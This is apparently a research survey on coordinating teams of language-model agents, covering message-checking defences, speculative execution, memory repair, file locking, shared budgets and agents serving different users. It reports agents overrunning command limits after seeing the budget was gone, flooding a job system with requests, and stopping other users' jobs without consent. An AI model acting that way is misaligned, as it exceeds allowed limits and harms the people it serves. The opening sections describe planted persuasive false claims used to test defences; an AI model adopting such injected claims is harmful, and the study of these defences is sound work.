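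| Method | Protected | Protected and usable | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 s |
| Low intervention | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 s |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 s |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 s |

Tokens and time are averages over the usable, protected runs. In a separate test, runs without any defence took 41 seconds and 7,365 tokens. The three policies add roughly 109, 138 and 177 seconds and 14,000, 23,000 and 50,000 tokens to those figures, although the two sets of runs may not match exactly. The policy that uses the least time and fewest tokens provides most of the protection. The strict policy gains another 5 percentage points but uses 2.7 times as many tokens.

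With each of its three policies, the layer prevented final adoption of the false claim in at least 89% of runs on average, but some settings did worse. Under low intervention, LangGraph teams avoided adopting the claim in only 58% of runs when it was presented as company policy. When it was presented as a security fix, none of the three policies protected LangGraph teams in more than 77% of runs. The averages also include plain false claims, which teams seldom ended up adopting even without a defence. For the two persuasive versions alone, the three policies protected 86%, 90% and 93% of runs, compared with about 2% for undefended teams.

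More checking didn't always give more protection. On general knowledge questions, the low-intervention policy protected 93% of runs and the strict policy protected 89%. When the layer could find errors but not block or return them, it protected only 3% of runs and still used 35,000 tokens. Without splitting messages into claims, the layer protected 40%.

These results may not carry over to ordinary mistakes. A planted change of data source probably often contradicts something already on record, so it is marked red. The misread savings figure would be marked yellow because no earlier claim mentions it. The low-intervention policy would pass it on with a tag, and in Gong and colleagues' tests such a label made no difference. The stricter policies would catch it only if the check reached the right column of the table. In the experiments, the researchers built the knowledge base for these checks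 themselves.

On a set of labelled claims, the small model that assigns green marks wrongly marked 2.3% of unsupported claims as supported, compared with 20.5% for GPT-4o-mini, and it took 0.15 seconds per claim instead of 0.68. These percentages come from only about 50 claims, five of which the small model marked green. Xie and colleagues don't report how often the layer blocked true claims or whether the final products solved their tasks, so the "usable" column doesn't measure accuracy.

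### Holding a result or releasing it first

The policies that Xie and colleagues describe all check a message before passing it on, so the receivers have to wait for the check. A system can instead release a result at once, check it in the background, and withdraw it if it fails.

As an illustration, suppose a check takes 20 seconds, 10% of results are wrong, and a wrong result costs 120 seconds of lost work once others have used it. Holding every result costs 20 seconds each time. Releasing first costs 0.1 × 120 = 12 seconds on average, so it is faster. In general, releasing is faster as long as

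error rate × lost work < checking time

With these numbers, the two are equal at an error rate of 17%. The balance shifts easily:

| Situation | Hold | Release first |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 20 s | 12 s |
| 25% of results are wrong | 20 s | 30 s |
| Other results build on it, so 300 s are lost | 20 s | 30 s |
| The check also rejects 10% of the right results | 20 s | 22.8 s |

The work that a reader does during the check accounts for at most 20 of the 120 seconds. The rest is the time needed to find and discard everything that depended on the result and to repeat any long steps. If this clean-up took no time, releasing the result before checking it would always be faster. Holding the result also wastes less than 20 seconds if the readers have other work to do in the meantime.

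An agent that acts on a wrong result may send an email, make a payment or delete a file, and sometimes nobody can undo the damage. If putting it right takes an hour, releasing results before checking them loses an average of 0.1 × 3,600 = 360 seconds. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) sets a strict condition instead of treating such effects as another factor to weigh. A step may run ahead of a check only if it has no outside effects, if repeating it with the right input overwrites the wrong effect, or if the system holds the effect back until the check passes. Teams could therefore search and calculate with an unchecked savings figure but not email the answer to the user.

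### Running ahead while a check is under way

Sherlock checks only a few steps and releases results early. To decide which steps to check, Ro and colleagues introduced faults into more than 100 workflows and measured how much each one changed the final result. Faults in the last step did the most damage, because no later step could correct them. Faults in the first step came next, followed by faults in steps that combine many inputs. The number of steps that read a result made little difference, although one would expect it to matter in a shared memory.

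Sherlock spends its checking budget in that order. For each chosen step, a trained model picks the check with the best value of

accuracy gain − λ × cost

where λ sets how much the user minds the cost. The following steps start while the check runs, but only those that can finish before it does. If a check takes 20 seconds and the next three steps take 8, 7 and 10 seconds, the first two can run ahead. The expected waste is

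(1 − m) × cost of the steps that ran ahead, including their own checks

where m is the match rate, the probability that the check leaves the result unchanged. If the two steps cost 6 cents together, the average waste is 1.2 cents at a match rate of 0.8. On instruction, coding and mathematics tasks, match rates were commonly above 0.6 to 0.8. For some checks on tool tasks they fell to between 0.10 and 0.13, and at 0.12 the waste is 5.3 of the 6 cents.

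When a check changes a result on instruction and tool tasks, Sherlock keeps later work based on the old version if the old and new versions are similar enough by ROUGE-L, the word-sequence measure that A-MAC also uses. With shared figures, the system might keep work based on the wrong number, because "Country X had savings of 33% of GDP in 2001" and the same sentence with "36%" share nine of their ten words. For code and mathematics, Ro and colleagues found that such measures were no better than chance, so Sherlock always discards the later work when a check changes a result.

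Sherlock raised accuracy by an average of 18.3% over the same workflows without checks. Compared with waiting for each check before continuing, running ahead shortened the time until all checks were complete by 22%, 31% and 49% on three benchmarks. The steps themselves finished 51% to 63% sooner, but an answer used at that point has not been fully checked. The steps ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and newer models may need fewer corrections. Each test also involved one workflow rather than several teams with a shared memory.

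*TomasuLLM* (2026) lets agents start later tool calls before earlier ones have returned, but keeps the effects in a separate layer until it can justify them from confirmed state. This made agents 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast on newer programming benchmarks, and an audit of 4,010 records found no wrongly accepted result. The system checks its own predictions about what to run, but not whether an agent has drawn the right conclusion from a table.

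### Withdrawing a result

To withdraw an entry, a system needs a record of which agents used it and for what. If it deletes only the misread figure, Team 2's list of remaining countries stays in memory with the country missing. A log of which agents opened each entry is easy to keep, but it doesn't show which later claims relied on the entry. Agents don't reliably declare this when asked. In Li and colleagues' experiments, agents running Qwen3.5-9B never declared that a claim came from the shared memory.

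In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the system itself records which entries and observations each claim, plan and action used. Once someone identifies a faulty entry, the method follows these links forward to everything that may depend on it. It keeps any item that an unaffected source also supports. It then deletes the faulty entry, sets aside entries derived from it, and repeats only the affected steps that lead to the final answer. In the savings example, Team 2 would rebuild its list, but nobody would have to download the file again.

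In 150 test cases, this produced a correct new answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a repair directed by a language model, and it used 41.8% fewer model calls. It also kept all the sound memories. However, the failure came back in 26.6% of cases when the agent used the repaired memory again, compared with 12.1% for the more thorough repair by a model. One likely weak point is that the method keeps an item if even one of its sources is unaffected. For example, it keeps a plan that sets both a destination and a budget even if the sound source supports only the destination. The tests also named the faulty entries in advance, so the results don't include the time and mistakes involved in finding them.

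Deleting everything that depends on a withdrawn entry would be simpler but wasteful. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) points out that a second source may still support a conclusion, and recommends splitting results into narrow claims, each with its own evidence. If Team 3 had excluded the same country because of its 2005 figure, the team's conclusion could stay.

*MemTX* (2026) handles dependent items according to their type. It revokes beliefs and sets summaries aside for rebuilding. It reverses actions where possible and otherwise only logs them. It never repairs unrecorded dependencies.

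The same records help with results that go out of date, such as the note about a bug on line 40. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) describes storing the reasons for each verdict and consulting them before an agent reuses it. This was nearly as safe as rechecking everything and took 37% fewer checking calls, provided that the agent had recorded the reasons.

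## Agents that write to the same files or budget

The World Bank's figure for 2001 stays the same while agents work with it. A program they are editing or a budget they are spending does not, so what an agent reads can be correct at the time and wrong when the agent uses it. Suppose that two agents are working on the code of a web shop in the same folder:

| Minute | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
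| 0 | Reads `shipping.py` and `settings.py` | Reads the same two files |
| 3 | Changes `shipping.py` to expect weights in grams instead of kilograms | |
| 4 | Adds an express rate to `settings.py` | |
| 6 | | Writes a checkout page that passes weights in kilograms |
| 7 | | Adds a currency to its old copy of `settings.py` and saves it |
| 9 | Sees "add €2 packaging charge" on the to-do list and adds it to `shipping.py` | Sees the same item and adds the charge to the checkout page |

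Neither agent reasoned incorrectly, but their combined work contains three errors. The checkout page now charges a 2-kilogram parcel as if it weighed 2 grams. This is a stale read, because B relied on information that stopped being true at minute 3. B's save at minute 7 is an overwritten edit, because it erased A's express rate. The packaging charge is a duplicated action, so customers pay it twice.

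*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure on a live cluster of servers. One agent had to find and repair every service running a faulty software version. Another had to create a test copy of one of these services, called geo. The repairing agent listed the services before the copy existed, and the other agent read geo's version before the repair. The copy therefore kept the faulty version, and both agents reported success. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have had the right version.

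### Locks and version checks

An agent can lock a file, which makes the others wait until the agent releases it. The agent has to hold the lock from when it reads the file until it has saved its changes. If A and B locked `settings.py` only while saving it, B would still save its old copy after A and erase the express rate. B would also need a lock on `shipping.py`, although it only reads that file. To prevent the double packaging charge, the agents would have to lock items on the to-do list too.

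A version check lets all agents work at the same time and looks for conflicts only when one of them saves. In STORM, the system in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), every file has a version number that increases by one with each change. To save a file, an agent must state which version it read, and STORM also checks the other files the agent has read. If any of these files has changed since the agent read it, STORM rejects the save and returns the current file, a list of the changes and the names of any other outdated files. It then briefly reserves the file for the rejected agent, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

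In the web shop example, B finishes its two files at minute 7 if nothing stops it. With locks, B can't start until A finishes at minute 4, so it finishes at minute 11. With a version check, the system rejects the checkout page at minute 6. B then finishes at minute 13 if it has to start over, or at minute 9 if it only has to correct the two files, at a minute each. So whether a version check is faster than a lock depends mainly on how much work an agent can keep after a rejection.

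Lyu and colleagues found the same order in tests on ten workloads in which agents competed for the same state. Compared with running the agents one after another, locks made them only 1.04 times as fast. Agents deadlocked 0.81 times per trial, each waiting for something another had locked. Version checks with a full restart were slower than the one-at-a-time baseline (0.93 times as fast) and used 1.83 times as many tokens. Agents without any control were fast, but only 13% of trials passed.

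The paper's own system, CoAgent, applies each change immediately and notifies any agent that has already read something the change affects. That agent judges whether the change matters and redoes only the steps that depended on the old value. If changes took effect in the wrong order, the system undoes and reapplies them. CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running one agent at a time, used 15% more tokens, and came within 5% of the one-at-a-time runs' correctness. The method depends on the agents' judgement, and in 5% of trials one inexpensive model misjudged whether a change mattered. CoAgent also needs a way to undo each change. Where agents rarely touch the same files, locks and restarts would cause less waiting and repeated work than they did in these tests.

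A version check can also reject work that is still correct. If A had only added a comment to `shipping.py`, B's checkout page would have been fine. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) distinguishes three checks: whether anything has changed, whether anything the agent read has changed, and whether the condition its action depends on still holds. The checkout page depends on the shipping function expecting kilograms. Checking that condition would avoid unnecessary rework, but someone has to write it down.

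Checking for conflicts only when an agent saves misses cases where an agent reads something and passes on a decision without saving anything. In a test with GPT-4o described in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), this happened in 3 of 100 sessions. One agent read a ticket and handed over its decision, another agent then changed the ticket, and no check ran. The paper recommends locking data before an agent reads it when a wasted model call is worse than a missed chance to work together.

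### Separate copies and single writers

Each agent can also work on its own copy of the files and merge its changes later. No agent has to wait during the work, but someone may have to resolve conflicts at the end. Git, the program usually used for this, merges changes to different parts of a file and reports a conflict when two agents changed the same lines. It would probably keep both A's express rate and B's currency. But it would also merge the checkout page with the wrong unit, because that page is a new file and doesn't conflict with any other change.

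*Contract-Coding* (2026) keeps both agents' additions when they change the same specification. If one agent adds a width and the other a colour, a rule that keeps only the last version would lose one of them, and code that uses the lost one would fail. In the web shop, though, keeping everything would also keep both packaging charges.

Conflicts that git can detect are fairly common when coding agents work in parallel. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) by coding agents, 79% of which were open at the same time as another agent's. When the researchers replayed pairs of pull requests, 20% of pairs from the same coding product conflicted, compared with 42% of pairs from different products. The difference was not statistically significant when they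 compared pairs within the same repositories (p = 0.078). These rates count only conflicts in the text, so they leave out mistakes such as using the wrong unit.

With a single designated writer, one agent applies the changes that the others propose. The writer can notice that two proposals contain the same packaging charge, but it can also delay the other agents. If each agent proposes a change every five minutes and the writer needs one minute per change, four agents keep it busy 80% of the time. With six agents, proposals arrive faster than it can apply them.

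Giving every file its own owner avoids this queue and prevents overwritten edits, but it doesn't prevent stale reads. The two agents on the cluster never changed the same service, but one still copied a faulty version from a service that the other was about to repair.

### Dividing the work beforehand

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested how much faster agents finish a coding project when they share it, and whether assigning the work in advance helps. They used three small projects: a library of mathematical functions, an analysis of sales data and a program that draws graphics. Each project had 20 subtasks, each of which was to write one function in its own file. One to five copies of the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2) worked on a project. The researchers ran every combination five times.

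They also varied how many subtasks had to wait for others. Some projects had a chain of 2 subtasks and 18 independent ones, some had a chain of 10, and some had a chain of 16. They compared the results with Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for the highest speed-up that N processors can reach when a share p of the work can be divided:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

The formula assumes that the divisible work doesn't overlap with the rest. In these projects it can, because one agent can work through the chain while the others do the independent subtasks. If all subtasks take equally long, five agents can therefore do better than the formula allows:

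| Independent subtasks | p | Amdahl's limit, five agents | Limit with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 0.9 | 3.57 | 5.00 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| 4 of 20 | 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.25 |

When a program assigned the subtasks in advance, more divisible projects had larger speed-ups, as expected. On the most divisible projects, the speed-up was still only about 2.2 across team sizes, significantly below Amdahl's limit, though the shortfall was not significant for Claude Sonnet 4.6 considered separately. The true limit is higher than the one used here, so the teams lost more time than this comparison suggests. On projects with a chain of 16 subtasks, teams were on average only 1.13 times as fast as one agent but used 5.83 times as many tokens.

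Teams whose agents chose their own subtasks were typically slower than a single agent, with a median speed-up of 0.88, compared with 1.36 for teams with assigned work. Their median number of failed tests was 19, compared with 4 for the teams with assigned work. Agents edited the same file at the same time, replaced files that a teammate had finished, and started functions before the ones they depended on were ready. In one run, three agents all claimed the first subtask, and one planned to round numbers to two decimal places while another planned to round to three. A lock blocked edits to a file while another agent held it, but an agent could still replace the file once it was free.

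The agents also spent time on messages that achieved nothing. These made up 45% of replies in one run with Gemini, including several in which an agent with no work left congratulated a teammate. An agent running Claude said in 13 consecutive rounds that it was still blocked.

Fixed assignments also have a drawback, since a fast agent can't take over a slow one's work. The slowest agent in a round took a median of 2.64 seconds longer than the average with assigned work, and 1.42 seconds longer when agents chose their own. The time saved by letting agents choose was far too little to make up for the conflicts.

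The comparison probably overstates what a coordinating agent could achieve. The program that assigned the work knew every dependency beforehand and took almost no time, while a coordinating agent would have to work out the dependencies and could get them wrong. On the other hand, only the self-organising teams ran out of rounds. The researchers repeated those runs 91 times and left the final failures out of the results, so self-organisation was even less reliable than the median speed-up suggests.

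### Longer projects and larger groups

Real projects rarely come with a complete list of subtasks. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns C code into machine code. They produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

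There was no orchestrator, so each agent chose a task and claimed it by adding a small file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git made the second one choose another. Each agent worked on its own copy, merged the others' changes into it and uploaded the result. Conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them.

This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could pick a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was effectively a single task. All of them ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one.

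Carlini solved this with a new test program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to be in that selection. Different agents therefore found different bugs and could work in parallel again. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini also added automatic tests that blocked such changes. This is one developer's experience, with no single-agent run for comparison, so it doesn't show how much time the team of agents saved.

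Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with different models in which groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game in a shared repository. Larger groups merged a smaller share of their pull requests, and the drop was steep for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, Sonnet opened 876 pull requests and Opus opened 980, but they closed few of them. The agents often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them.

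Newer models merged most of their changes, but Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so mainly because the agents running each model stayed out of one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files a fair amount and still merged most of their work. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. All the games were bad, even when the group had merged most of its changes.

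Identical agents can also collide because they make the same choices. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch (a separate line of changes in git) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Adding each agent's number to its branch name would prevent this, but the same tendency can lead many agents to pick the same task.

Sharing is easier when agents don't build on each other's work. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, with a forum where they could coordinate. Using Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 with 6.5 million. But the separate agents had to stay in the core code, and about half of the flaws the group found were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the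 two methods together found more than either did alone.

### Shared budgets

Agents can exhaust a shared resource even if each one's requests seem reasonable. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that asked for a slot 30 times per second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

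Telling agents how much of the budget is left doesn't solve this. In *Global Coherence* (2026), teams running GPT-6 Sol were allowed 20 commands in total but used 57 to 72. When they could see the current count, the median fell from 70 to 29, but four of five teams still exceeded the limit. If two agents both see a count of 19 and each run one more command, the total reaches 21. This can explain an overrun of one or two commands. The median overrun was nine, probably because agents also kept running commands after they could see that the budget was gone.

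A limit of 20 commands holds if the system refuses the 21st, or if each agent has its own quota. Quotas are simple but can leave part of the budget unused. If four agents get five commands each, one that needs eight has to stop while another may have three left over. The system also has to limit the right quantity. An earlier guard in the same study made no difference because it counted entries in an internal ledger, while the teams were exceeding their limit on commands.

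### Agents that serve different users

The agents in all these teams had a common task, but *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different user while sharing something with the others. It compared such teams with a single coordinator that received every user's request. The separate agents were at a disadvantage both because their users wanted different things and because each agent at first knew only its own user's request. A team working on one question has only the second problem, so the results may overstate such a team's difficulties.

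In one setting, 4 to 16 research agents shared a token budget too small for all their jobs. The score was the value of the completed jobs, as a percentage of the best possible result. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator reached 64%, while separate agents reached 30% when they could send messages and 7% when they couldn't. In larger groups, many agents never acted. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted at all fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen.

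Agents running GPT or Qwen models also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs where this happened usually scored higher, so a better result for the group could involve harm to individual users.

In a second setting, a shared priority list helped teams of four agents that used the same one or two machines to test code and couldn't merge every change before a deadline. Opus 5 teams achieved 81% of the best possible value, compared with 92% for the coordinator. They reached 97% with a leader, a shared priority list and an instruction to drop the least important change. They did about as well with the list alone, which suggests that they mainly lacked a shared order of priority.

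More communication didn't always help. In a third setting, agents booked urgent patients into a clinic's full calendar and could read shared patient notes. Opus 5 agents that could also message each other booked the urgent patient in time and found a new slot for the displaced patient in 69.5% of cases, compared with 81.0% for agents with only the notes and calendar. Clearer booking instructions raised the messaging agents' success rate to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

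In the last setting, groups placed food orders and made bookings, and one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. With Opus 5, a coordinator fulfilled the request in 88% of cases and separate agents in 44%. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 75% and 37%. Across four models, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order in 94% to 99% of completed team orders, but that agent had the request in its context before ordering in only 47% to 67%. When it did not, the order was a stale read, based on an outdated view of the group's wishes.

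Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with different remedies. The table shows how many of these reruns fulfilled the request:

| Remedy | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None, just a rerun | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a leader may place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order while messages are unread | 73.1% | 62.3% |

The plain rerun matters because many failed orders succeed on a second attempt by chance. Letting only a leader place the order made almost no difference, because the leader could still order too early. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages worked much better. This is like a version check, but for the latest messages instead of the latest file.

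Written rules were less dependable than the coordinator. In new runs, the researchers told agents not to order before everyone had chosen something, and not to change another user's items without a message from that user's agent. The share of requests fulfilled rose from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5, still well below the share with the coordinator. More than 90% of the changes to other users' items that went against the special request still came before any message from the user's agent.
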